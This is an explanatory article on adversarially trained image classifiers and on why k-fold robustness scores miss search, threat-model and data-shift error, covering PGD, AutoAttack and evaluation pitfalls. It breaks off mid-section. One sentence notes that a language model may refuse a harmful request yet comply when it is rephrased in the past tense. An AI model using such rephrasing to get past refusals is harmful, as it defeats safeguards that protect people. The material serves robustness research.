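# Adversarially trained classifiers under distribution shift, and what k-fold robustness scores leave out

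## Adversarial training, cross-validation and distribution shift

An adversarially trained classifier is a machine-learning model that learned to sort inputs into categories from examples altered to make it fail. Developers train classifiers this way when somebody may have a reason to fool them. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) lists vision for autonomous cars, face recognition and malware detection as examples. The usual evidence that the training worked is the percentage of attacked test inputs that the classifier still gets right, often averaged over several splits of one dataset in a procedure called cross-validation. That percentage comes from one dataset and one method of attack, so it leaves out the other data and attackers that a classifier encounters in use.

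### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A classifier is a function $f_\theta$ that takes an input $x$ (for an image, its pixel values) and returns one label from a fixed set. The weights $\theta$ are numbers that training adjusts to lower a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, which is large when the classifier gives a low probability to the correct label $y$. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, describe the trained classifier as dividing the space of all possible inputs into regions, each with one label. They note that nearly every ordinary input lies very close to a border in at least some directions.

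An adversarial example is an input changed, within stated limits, to push it over such a border so that the classifier gets it wrong. The best-known one comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took a photograph from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and moved every pixel value up or down by 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. The picture looks the same to a person, but *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review that reprints it, gives the label as "panda" before the change and "gibbon" after it.

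Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products, to explain why so small a change matters. Suppose the input has $n$ values, the weights have average size $m$, and the attacker moves every value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign. The total then rises by $\varepsilon m n$. No value has changed by more than $\varepsilon$, but a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, and every change pushes the total in the same direction. They argue that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same attack to work. Random noise of the same size does much less harm because its effects on the total mostly cancel.

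### Threat models, norms and budgets

Any classifier fails if the attacker may replace the panda with a real gibbon, so a claim of robustness needs a threat model, which specifies the set of alterations $\Delta$ that the attacker can make and what the attacker knows about the classifier. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust image classifiers, assumes a "white-box" attacker, who knows the model completely. A "black-box" attacker has no access to the model's internals.

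Most published work limits the alteration $\delta$ by its size in some norm:

$$\|\delta\|_p = \left(\sum_k |\delta_k|^p\right)^{1/p} \le \varepsilon$$

Here $\delta_k$ is the change to the $k$-th pixel value and $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget. With $p = 1$, the norm is the sum of the sizes of all the changes, so an attacker can change a few pixels a great deal and stay within the budget. With $p = 2$, it is the straight-line distance between the two images. As $p$ goes to infinity, only the largest change counts, so an attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ budget can change every pixel by up to $\varepsilon$.

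The $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ norms measure different properties of an alteration, so a limit in one can't be converted into an equivalent limit in another. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, where each image has 3,072 values (32 by 32 pixels in three colours). For these images, RobustBench uses a budget of 8/255 in $\ell_\infty$ or 0.5 in $\ell_2$, with pixel values running from 0 to 1, and each budget permits alterations that the other forbids. Changing every value by 8/255 exactly meets the $\ell_\infty$ limit, but the alteration has an $\ell_2$ length of about 1.74, more than three times the $\ell_2$ budget, and an $\ell_1$ length of about 96. Changing a single value by 0.5 exactly meets the $\ell_2$ limit but is about 16 times the $\ell_\infty$ limit.

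The budget should also be small enough that the correct label stays correct. Mądry and colleagues cite an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at $\varepsilon = 0.7$ in $\ell_\infty$, but an attacker who can move each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey, which no classifier can label reliably. But Croce and colleagues concede that resistance to small $\ell_p$ alterations is necessary but not sufficient, because an attacker outside the laboratory may rotate an image or shift its colours instead.

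### Finding the alteration: FGSM and PGD

An attack is a procedure that searches the permitted alterations for one that makes the classifier fail. The two attacks most relevant below both use the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which measures how fast the loss changes as each pixel value increases.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step:

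$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

The fast gradient sign method keeps only the sign of each gradient entry and moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, this one step with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ made a neural network misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits. For a simple linear classifier, no other alteration within the $\ell_\infty$ budget raises the loss more. A deep network's loss is not linear, so the direction that raises it fastest at $x$ may not lead to the worst point within the budget. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, stress that the method was designed to be fast, not to find the best attack.

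Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and looks at the gradient afresh before each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\Delta}\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

The attacker usually starts from a random point inside the budget, computes the gradient there, and moves every pixel by the step size $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi$ then brings the image back inside the permitted set. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget, it moves any pixel more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value back to that limit. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained against seven steps of size 2 with a budget of 8, on the scale from 0 to 255. Seven such steps could move a pixel 14 levels, which would exceed the budget without the projection.

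To test how well PGD finds the worst case, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, and they conjectured that an attack relying only on gradients would not find anything much worse. This is decent evidence about $\ell_\infty$ attacks on the networks they examined, but, as they acknowledge, it is not a proof, because an isolated worse point could exist that none of the restarts reached.

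### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss on the training inputs small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the loss small on the worst permitted alteration of each input. Mądry and colleagues write it as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

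where $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution from which inputs and their labels come. The inner maximisation is the attack: hold the weights fixed and search for the $\delta$ that hurts most. The outer minimisation is the training: hold those altered inputs fixed and change the weights so that the loss on them falls. In practice the developer takes a small batch of training images, runs PGD on each against the current network, updates the weights on the altered images with their original labels, and goes on to the next batch. The attack has to run again every time, because an alteration that fooled the network an hour ago may no longer do so. This makes the method expensive. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues put the cost at up to fifty times that of standard training.

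Searching for the worst case is worth the effort. Goodfellow and colleagues used an early form of adversarial training that gave equal weight to clean digits and digits altered by FGSM, and the error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. When they trained on digits with random changes of the same size instead, the error rate on FGSM examples was still 86.2%.

But the formula contains a true maximum, while training uses only what the chosen attack finds, and the two can differ greatly. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on FGSM examples with a large budget, the networks overfitted to the narrow set of alterations that FGSM produces and had no robustness against PGD under the same threat model.

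### Robust accuracy and robust risk

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier still gets right after a stated attack. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that it gets wrong. The attack should be stated because the score depends on it. One CIFAR-10 network tested by Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly. Under attacks with the same perturbation budget, it scored 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against seven-step PGD, and 45.8% against twenty-step PGD.

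These figures estimate the share of inputs that the classifier gets right under *every* permitted alteration. Croce and colleagues note that computing this share exactly is intractable in general. An attack gives an upper bound on it, because each success proves a weakness but the attack may miss other alterations that would also fool the classifier.

There is a separate gap between the inputs that a developer has and the inputs that exist. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, set it out with two definitions. Write $\ell_{\mathrm{rob}}(x, y; \theta)$ for the worst loss within the permitted alterations of $x$. The population robust risk is its average over the whole distribution $q$ of inputs and labels:

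$$R_{\mathrm{pop}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q}\left[\ell_{\mathrm{rob}}(x,y;\theta)\right]$$

The empirical robust risk is the same average over a finite dataset of $n$ examples:

$$R_{\mathrm{emp}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_{\mathrm{rob}}(x_i,y_i;\theta)$$

Developers minimise the empirical risk because the dataset is what they have, and they hope this also lowers the population risk. Hu and colleagues distinguish two reasons it might not. The attack may not find the worst alteration around a training input, or the training inputs may cover the distribution poorly. They work on language models, where poor coverage is easy to see. A model may refuse a harmful request wrapped in an optimised string of characters but comply when the same request is in the past tense, and a stronger search around the old training prompts would not have fixed this.

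### K-fold cross-validation

A score on the training data says little about new inputs. As scikit-learn's *Cross-validation*, a page in the manual of a widely used software library, points out, a model that merely repeated the labels it had seen would score perfectly there and predict nothing useful. Developers therefore hold some data back. K-fold cross-validation lets every example serve as held-back data once. For a robustness test with 10,000 labelled images and $k = 5$ it goes as follows:

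1. Shuffle the images and divide them into five folds of 2,000.
2. Set the first fold aside and adversarially train a classifier on the other 8,000 images.
3. Attack each of the 2,000 held-out images, using the classifier just trained, and record whether it still gives the correct label.
4. Repeat with each other fold set aside in turn, training a new classifier from scratch each time.
5. Average the 10,000 results.

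In the notation of Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, with accuracy under attack in place of their general error measure, the score is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{RA}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\;\sum_{i \in I_j} \mathbf{1}\left\{ f_{\theta^{(-j)}}(x_i + \delta_i) = y_i \right\}$$

where $I_j$ is the $j$-th fold, $\theta^{(-j)}$ are the weights of the classifier trained without it, $\delta_i$ is the alteration that the attack found for image $i$, and the term in braces counts 1 when the label is correct and 0 when it is not.

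Bates and colleagues state the underlying assumption that the examples are independent draws from a single distribution $P$, and that the future input on which the developer wants to know the error is another draw from $P$. O'Connell and Speiser (2026) still assume an independent sample from one population in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*. When this assumption holds, a held-out fold is a fair substitute for future inputs, though the score can still mislead for purely statistical reasons.

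The shuffle in step 1 makes each fold resemble the rest of the dataset, but it doesn't make the dataset more representative of the world. If every image came from one hospital's scanner, all five folds contain only images from that scanner, and the average score doesn't measure performance on any other. K-fold cross-validation with random folds tests only on in-distribution inputs, which come from the same source as the training data and are gathered in the same way.

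### Dataset shift and threat shift

*Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues) defines dataset shift broadly, as any difference in the joint distribution of inputs and outputs between training and testing. Adversarial robustness needs a narrower definition, since the attack can change as well as the data. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of robustness outside the training distribution, separates changes in the data from changes in the attack.

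Dataset shift is a difference between the training inputs and later inputs, with the type of attack unchanged. For example, a classifier trained on clear photographs might later receive photographs of the same kinds of object in fog. The attacker still uses an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, but now perturbs foggy images.

Threat shift is a difference between the attacks used in training and those used later, with the clean inputs unchanged. For example, the attacker may now have a budget of 12/255, work in the $\ell_2$ norm, or recolour the image in a way that no $\ell_p$ budget describes.

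Li and colleagues found that robust accuracy fell on average under both kinds of shift, but that models with higher in-distribution scores generally also scored higher under shift. A developer's in-distribution score is therefore useful evidence of robustness under shift, but doesn't guarantee it.

Suppose a developer selling a classifier reports 60% robust accuracy over five folds, under PGD with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. The buyer will run the classifier on photographs from different cameras, and attackers will choose their own methods. What can the buyer conclude from the 60%?

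## What a k-fold robustness score measures

The buyer can conclude that five classifiers, trained with the seller's method, correctly labelled about 60% of the seller's images under the seller's attack. The buyer wants to know how often one particular classifier will fail on the buyer's photographs, against attackers who choose their own methods. Four kinds of error separate these two figures, and cross-validation partly reduces only one of them.

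### Four errors between the score and deployment

Write $P$ for the distribution of the seller's images and $Q$ for the distribution of the buyer's. $A$ is the seller's attack, $\Delta$ is the threat model that the attack searches, and $\Delta'$ is the set of alterations open to real attackers. For the shipped classifier, $R_P^{A}$ is the share of inputs from $P$ that it gets wrong under attack $A$, and $R_P^{\Delta}$ is the share for which at least one alteration in $\Delta$ makes it fail. The k-fold estimate of the error is $\widehat{R}_k = 1 - \widehat{\mathrm{RA}}$, which is 40% in the seller's case. The robust error in deployment is $R_Q^{\Delta'}$, and it differs from the estimate by

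$$R_Q^{\Delta'} - \widehat{R}_k = \underbrace{\left(R_P^{A} - \widehat{R}_k\right)}_{\text{sampling and selection}} + \underbrace{\left(R_P^{\Delta} - R_P^{A}\right)}_{\text{search}} + \underbrace{\left(R_P^{\Delta'} - R_P^{\Delta}\right)}_{\text{threat model}} + \underbrace{\left(R_Q^{\Delta'} - R_P^{\Delta'}\right)}_{\text{data}}$$

The equation is exact because each intermediate quantity is added once and subtracted once. It extends Hu and colleagues' distinction between a weak search and poor coverage of the data.

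As an invented example, suppose the k-fold estimate of the error under attack is 40%. On unlimited images from the seller's source, the shipped classifier would get 41% wrong under the seller's PGD attack, and a perfect search of the same threat model would raise this to 45%. Real attackers have a perturbation budget of 12/255, not 8/255, which raises the error to 57%, and images from the buyer's cameras raise it to 65%. The k-fold estimate is then 25 points too low, with 1 point coming from sampling and selection, 4 from the search, 12 from the threat model and 8 from the data.

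The number of folds appears only in $\widehat{R}_k$, so using ten folds instead of five could change only the 1 point. Extra folds don't make PGD a stronger attack, increase its budget or add images from another camera.

The search error can't be negative, because every alteration the attack finds belongs to $\Delta$. The other errors can be positive or negative. For example, the score might be too low for a buyer whose attackers have a smaller budget than the seller assumed.

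### Five classifiers, none of them shipped

A five-fold test involves training five classifiers. The developer then usually trains a sixth on all 10,000 images and ships that one, without attacking it on images outside its training set. The score describes the sixth classifier only to the extent that this classifier resembles the other five.

Bates and colleagues distinguish the error of the model fitted to a particular dataset from the average error of models fitted to many datasets of the same size. For ordinary linear regression with normally distributed noise, they proved that cross-validation estimates the average error better than it estimates the fitted model's error. If the inputs stay fixed and only the noise in the outcomes varies, the cross-validation score and the fitted model's true error are statistically independent. This is because the score depends only on the residuals (the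 misfit left over after fitting), the true error depends on the fitted coefficients, and in this setting residuals and coefficients are independent. The score therefore can't show whether this particular model is better or worse than average, and a score computed from someone else's outcomes for the same inputs would be just as informative about it.

The proof covers linear regression, not neural networks, so a developer can't use it to judge how serious the problem is for an adversarially trained classifier. The problem matters most if training the same network twice gives noticeably different robustness.

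Each of the five classifiers also learned from fewer images than the shipped one, 8,000 instead of 10,000. A classifier trained on less data usually does worse, so the score tends to be slightly too low. Hu and colleagues note that robust learning needs especially large samples. Using more folds narrows the gap, since with ten folds each classifier trains on 9,000 images.

A developer who cares about one classifier can measure its robustness directly. They keep a test set out of all training, attack the finished classifier on it, and ship that classifier without retraining. This leaves less data for training, and the figure is less precise because it comes from fewer test examples than a k-fold score.

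### How precise the 60% is

The usual calculation treats the 10,000 results as independent coin tosses. At 60% robust accuracy, the standard error (the typical distance between an estimate and the quantity it estimates) would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.0049$$

or about 0.5 percentage points, for a 95% confidence interval from 59% to 61%. That is a precise answer to a question about one attack and one dataset. A single held-out test set of 2,000 images would give a standard error of 1.1 points.

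But the results of a k-fold test aren't independent. Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, write the variance of the score as a sum of three parts. With $n$ images in folds of $m$,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\widehat{R}_k) = \frac{1}{n}\sigma^2 + \frac{m-1}{n}\,\omega + \frac{n-m}{n}\,\gamma$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single result, $\omega$ is the covariance between two results in the same fold, and $\gamma$ is the covariance between two results in different folds. Results in the same fold come from the same classifier, so if its training went badly, many of them are wrong together. Results in different folds are related because any two of the five training sets share 6,000 images, and because each fold is also in the training data for the classifiers tested on the other folds.

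The coin-toss calculation includes $\sigma^2$ but ignores the covariances. Even tiny covariances can make it inaccurate, because 10,000 results form about 50 million pairs. Suppose $\omega$ and $\gamma$ are both 0.0001, which corresponds to a correlation of about 1 in 2,400 between any two results. The standard error is then 1.1 points, more than double the coin-toss figure.

Bengio and Grandvalet proved that no formula can estimate the covariances from the results and correct for them without bias for every distribution. They show that an unbiased formula would have to be built from products of pairs of results. The average value of such a product is a variance or covariance plus $\mu^2$, where $\mu$ is the true mean error. To reproduce the variance of the score, the formula must give the three parts of that variance the weights $1/n$, $(m-1)/n$ and $(n-m)/n$. These weights add up to 1,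 but they would have to add up to 0 to cancel $\mu^2$. Shuffling the images and rerunning the whole test doesn't help, because the second run uses the same 10,000 images and so isn't independent.

Bates and colleagues measured the size of this mistake in a simulated classification problem with 90 observations and 1,000 input variables. Confidence intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. They would have needed to be about 1.6 times as wide to reach the intended rate. In simulated linear regressions, Bengio and Grandvalet found that the covariance between folds shrank as the sample grew, because the algorithm returned almost the same model from every training set. When they added outliers, the covariance stayed about as important as $\sigma^2$ even with twenty examples for each free parameter.

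Both examples are small and use linear models, so the numbers may not carry over to a deep network with 10,000 images. But a result from O'Connell and Speiser gives a reason to expect some effect. They show that a formula that doesn't account for retraining is roughly right if the test uses the same smooth loss that training minimised, but leaves out part of the variance if the test uses another measure. Adversarial training minimises a smooth loss, while robustness is measured by counting right and wrong labels. It is therefore safest to treat 0.5 points as a lower limit on the standard error.

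O'Connell and Speiser also worked out that, to a first approximation, the variance of a k-fold score doesn't depend on $k$. A developer who moves from five folds to ten doubles the number of adversarial training runs and trains each classifier on slightly more data, but has about the same uncertainty as before. Their analysis leaves out the variation from a network's random starting weights, which adds to the total variance.

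### Robust overfitting and the choice of checkpoint

A network trains in many passes over the data, called epochs, and the developer can save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, after each one. In ordinary training the last checkpoint is usually close to the best. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that this isn't true of adversarial training. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 against PGD with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, and cut the learning rate (the size of each change to the weights) at epochs 100 and 150. Shortly after the first cut, the network got 43.2% of the attacked test images wrong. With further training, the error on the training images kept falling, but the error on the test images rose to 51.4% by the end.

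Rice and colleagues call this robust overfitting and found it on all four datasets they tried. When they continued training a published ImageNet network with a perturbation budget of 4/255, its robust error rose from 62.7% to 85.5%.

The choice of checkpoint therefore moved the CIFAR-10 score by about 8 points, some sixteen times the naive standard error above. It can also distort comparisons between methods. TRADES, a training method that balances errors on clean and attacked images, had a reported robust error of 43.4%, which researchers saw as a substantial improvement on plain PGD training. Rice and colleagues found that this figure relied on the checkpoint that did best on the test set. When they ran the TRADES code to the end, the error was 50.6%. Plain PGD training reached an error of 42.3% when they used the same network, attack and way of choosing a checkpoint as in the 43.4% result.

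Picking the checkpoint that does best on the test images is a form of cheating, even if unintended, because the test images then help choose the model. For this one choice, the effect seems small. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images and chose the checkpoint with the lowest robust error on those. It got 46.9% of the attacked test images wrong, compared with 46.7% for the checkpoint that did best on the test images.

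A developer who compares learning rates, network sizes and training budgets on the held-out fold, as well as checkpoints, has many more chances to pick a setting that scored well by luck. Suppose twenty settings all have a true robust accuracy of 60%, and their scores on 2,000 images vary independently. The best would score about 62% by luck alone. In practice the settings are tested on the same images, so their scores are correlated and the bias is smaller, but the best score still overstates the classifier's robust accuracy.

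The remedy is nested validation, which means making every choice inside the training folds. In the five-fold example, the developer sets aside 1,000 of the 8,000 training images, attacks them at each checkpoint, and uses the results to choose the checkpoint and all other settings. The held-out fold plays no part until the end. (Bates and colleagues use the similar name "nested cross-validation" for a different procedure, which corrects the width of confidence intervals and does nothing about tuning.)

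### Gradient masking

A robustness score counts an image as correct whenever the attack fails, even if the attack missed an alteration that would have fooled the classifier. Croce and colleagues point out that computing the exact robust accuracy for $\ell_p$ budgets is NP-hard even for a single-layer network, so nobody knows an efficient method that always works.

Certification methods prove, for some images, that no permitted alteration can fool the classifier, which gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. Attacks give an upper bound, and on MNIST the two can be very close. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) attacked a network with a certified robust accuracy of at least 93.32% and reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, so the attacks overestimated robust accuracy by at most 0.64 points. But they judged that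 certified defences did not yet match the robustness of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with large perturbation budgets. Most evaluations therefore rely on attacks alone.

PGD follows the gradient of the loss, so it fails when the gradient is zero or points the wrong way. Researchers call this gradient masking: adversarial examples exist close to the image, but the gradient doesn't lead to them. A network can have this problem simply because its outputs are large. Before it gives a label, the network computes a number $z_i$ for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. PGD usually tries to raise the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class. The gradient of this loss is

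$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\, \nabla_x z_i$$

When $p_y$ is very close to 1, all the coefficients are very close to 0. If a two-class classifier gives the correct class a logit 5 higher than the wrong class, $p_y$ is about 0.993 and the gradient is small but usable. Multiplying both logits by 100 doesn't change the label of any input, so the classifier is exactly as vulnerable as before. But the wrong class now has a probability of about $10^{-217}$, which rounds to zero in single precision. The whole gradient becomes zero, and PGD has no direction to move in.

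Croce and Hein showed this on a CIFAR-10 network that Atzmon and colleagues published. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD had little effect. When they divided the logits by a constant, which changes none of the network's decisions, the same attack found many more adversarial examples.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Training can also produce a network that resists one attack and no other. A network trained only on FGSM examples can lower its loss by becoming robust, or by reshaping the loss around each image so that FGSM's single step is harmless. The second happened to the networks that Mądry and colleagues trained on FGSM examples with a large budget, which had no robustness against PGD. *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning* (Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues, 2019) reports that a random step followed by an FGSM step can be enough to break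 a network trained this way.

Wong and colleagues named this failure catastrophic overfitting in 2020, and Rice and colleagues treat it as separate from robust overfitting. Robust overfitting raises the error on held-out images under the training attack, so a properly run k-fold test detects it. Catastrophic overfitting doesn't raise that error, so a classifier trained on FGSM examples could score similarly well against FGSM in all five folds and still have no robustness to PGD in any of them. Agreement among the folds is therefore not evidence that the attack was strong enough.

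### AutoAttack

The strength of PGD depends on settings that the tester chooses, above all the step size and the loss. Croce and Hein found that with a fixed step size, the loss usually stops rising after a few iterations, so a report of "1,000-step PGD" is weak evidence that the attack was strong. They designed AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with no settings for the tester to adjust.

Two of the four use Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size. It starts with steps of twice the budget and checks its progress at preset points, the first after 22% of the iterations and the later ones at shorter intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or the best loss so far has stalled, it halves the step size and starts again from the best point it has found. One of the two attacks raises the cross-entropy loss. The other uses a loss that Croce and Hein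 designed to avoid the problem of large logits:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{\max_{j \neq y} z_j - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. Multiplying every logit by 100 multiplies the top and the bottom of the fraction by the same amount, so the loss stays the same. AutoAttack uses a targeted form, which tries to push each image into nine different wrong classes in turn.

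The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change to the image that alters the classifier's label. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes instead of using gradients. It checks the classifier's output after each change and keeps those that help, for up to 5,000 tries per image. An image counts as correct only if the classifier still labels it correctly under all four attacks.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks without random components. For 48 of them, robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported, by more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for 8. The table gives the robust accuracy in per cent of four CIFAR-10 networks with $\ell_\infty$ budgets of about 8/255, under each attack separately and under all four together. The networks come from papers by Mądry, Atzmon, Xiao and Pang, each with colleagues.

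| Network | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Atzmon | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| Xiao | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |
| Pang | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |

The Pang network looks like the most robust in the table under one attack but has no robustness under another. On the Xiao network, FAB found no adversarial examples, while Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, did better than both versions of Auto-PGD. The combined robust accuracy of 18.50% is lower than under any single attack because the attacks succeeded on partly different images.

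The Mądry network is the most relevant to the buyer because it was trained with plain PGD. Its figure fell by only 3 points, and two later PGD-trained networks in the same study fell by 4 to 5. So adversarial training held up far better than many of the other defences, and a seller who tested it with ordinary PGD has probably not made a disastrous mistake. But 3 points is still six times the naive standard error of a 10,000-image test. If a seller reports "60%, plus or minus 1" under PGD, that margin covers sampling error but omits the larger error that can come from testing only with ordinary PGD.

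### Attacks adapted to the defence

An adaptive attack is one that the tester designs for a particular defence, knowing how it works. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test, not the best possible attack, and some defences can stop all four of its parts without making the classifier more robust. For this reason, RobustBench, the public ranking, excludes three types of classifier: those whose gradients are zero, those whose output is partly random, and those that solve an optimisation problem each time they classify an input. A developer who uses such a defence has to design an adaptive attack, because a good AutoAttack score would be weak evidence that the classifier is robust.

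AutoAttack can also overstate the robustness of defences that RobustBench accepts. In April 2026, the first entry in the RobustBench ranking for CIFAR-10 was a very large network trained with 300 million extra synthetic images. It classified 93.68% of clean images correctly and 73.71% under AutoAttack. The second entry, MeanSparse, adds an operation to the same network that removes small variations from its internal signals. It scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would put it first, but the operation also interferes with the gradient. A tester can get around this by running the real network forwards and substituting a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Auto-PGD with this change reduced MeanSparse's accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below the original network's 73.71%.

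On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, MeanSparse raised another network's RobustBench score from 42.67% to 44.78% under AutoAttack, but the adapted attack reduced it to 42.25%. In both cases, all of the apparent improvement was search error.

AutoAttack is still in common use. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), for example, used it on 1,024 validation images at several budgets. The paper also summarises Carlini and colleagues' 2019 advice to testers: use adaptive attacks, use several kinds of attack, and check that each one has converged, meaning that more iterations would not find more adversarial examples. A tester can easily check convergence by doubling the number of iterations and seeing whether robust accuracy falls.

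### The order of work

A sound k-fold test under attack has to keep the held-out images away from every earlier decision, and has to attack the classifier that it is scoring. For 10,000 images and five folds, the steps are:

1. Divide the original, unaltered images into five folds before creating any adversarial examples.
2. Hold out one fold, and set aside 1,000 of the other 8,000 images for validation.
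3. Train a new classifier on the remaining 7,000, crafting each training alteration against the current weights.
4. Attack the validation images with a multi-step attack at regular checkpoints, and use the results to choose the checkpoint and every other setting.
5. Attack the held-out fold with AutoAttack, and with an adaptive attack if the defence affects gradients. Craft all of these alterations against the classifier from step 4.
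6. Count an image as correct only if it survives every attack.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for the other folds, then report the average, the five separate scores, the norm, the budget and the attacks.

It is fine for tuning to pick different settings in different folds. The score then measures the seller's whole method, including how it chooses settings. The shipped classifier needs its own validation images, because without them the developer can't tell when robust overfitting has begun.

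A common mistake is to create the adversarial examples before splitting the data into folds. Suppose a developer makes one altered copy of each of the 10,000 images, shuffles all 20,000 together and divides them into five folds. For any held-out image, there is an 80% chance that the other version is in the training set. The two versions have the same label and differ by at most 8/255 in each pixel value, so a network can classify the held-out one correctly by memorising the other. With four altered copies of each image, 99.8% of held-out images have at least one near-duplicate in the training set. The score then partly measures memorisation, and may not reveal robust overfitting, which should lower it. More folds make the problem worse. With ten folds and one copy per image, the chance that the other version is in the training set rises from 80% to 90%. Developers can avoid the problem by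 splitting the originals first and keeping every altered copy in the same fold as its original.

The other mistake is to test a new classifier on adversarial examples saved from an old one. The attacker chose each change to fool the old classifier, so the comparison isn't fair, even though the test set is fixed and reusing it saves time. The linear model of Goodfellow and colleagues, in which all of the attacker's changes push the weighted total the same way, gives a rough idea of the effect. Suppose the new model has weights of the same size, but only 60% of them have the same sign as in the old model. Then 60% of the changes push the total towards an error and 40% push it back, so the attack has only a fifth of its original effect. The new model would look much more robust than the old one, although an attacker who used the new model's weights could move its total just as far.

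## Testing attacks that were not used in training

A classifier can resist the attack used in its training and still fail completely against another. Attackers don't have to stay within the $\ell_\infty$ budget used in training. They can bend the image slightly, recolour it, or change a few pixels a great deal. To measure how well robustness transfers to other attacks, a tester has to use attacks that were not part of training, and the result depends heavily on which ones the tester picks.

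### Two linear classifiers with opposite weaknesses

A linear classifier with 100 input values is enough to show why robustness depends on the attack. It chooses between two labels according to whether the weighted total of its inputs is above or below zero. Compare two sets of weights:

- concentrated: $w = (1, 0, \dots, 0)$
- spread: $w = (0.1, 0.1, \dots, 0.1)$

Both have an $\ell_2$ norm of 1. Suppose both classifiers give some input a total of 1, so an attacker has to lower the total by 1 to change the label.

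An attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $\varepsilon$ moves every value by $\varepsilon$ against the sign of its weight, which lowers the total by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. With an $\ell_1$ budget, the best plan is to spend everything on the value with the largest weight, which lowers the total by $\varepsilon\|w\|_\infty$. With an $\ell_2$ budget, the total falls by at most $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$. Each classifier therefore withstands any change smaller than the following:

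| Weights | $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Spread | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |

The concentrated classifier passes an $\ell_\infty$ test with a budget of 0.5, and the spread one fails. The results are reversed in an $\ell_1$ test with a budget of 5. An $\ell_2$ test gives the same result for both.

Adversarial training favours weights that resist the attack used in training. Training against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations favours a few large weights, because the worst-case loss is low when $\|w\|_1$ is small compared with the weighted sum on clean inputs. Training against $\ell_1$ perturbations favours many small weights instead.

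### A proof that one classifier can't always resist both

These two sets of weights leave open whether some better classifier could resist both attacks. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that for one simple problem no classifier can. In their problem, the correct label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the input has one strong feature and $d$ weak ones:

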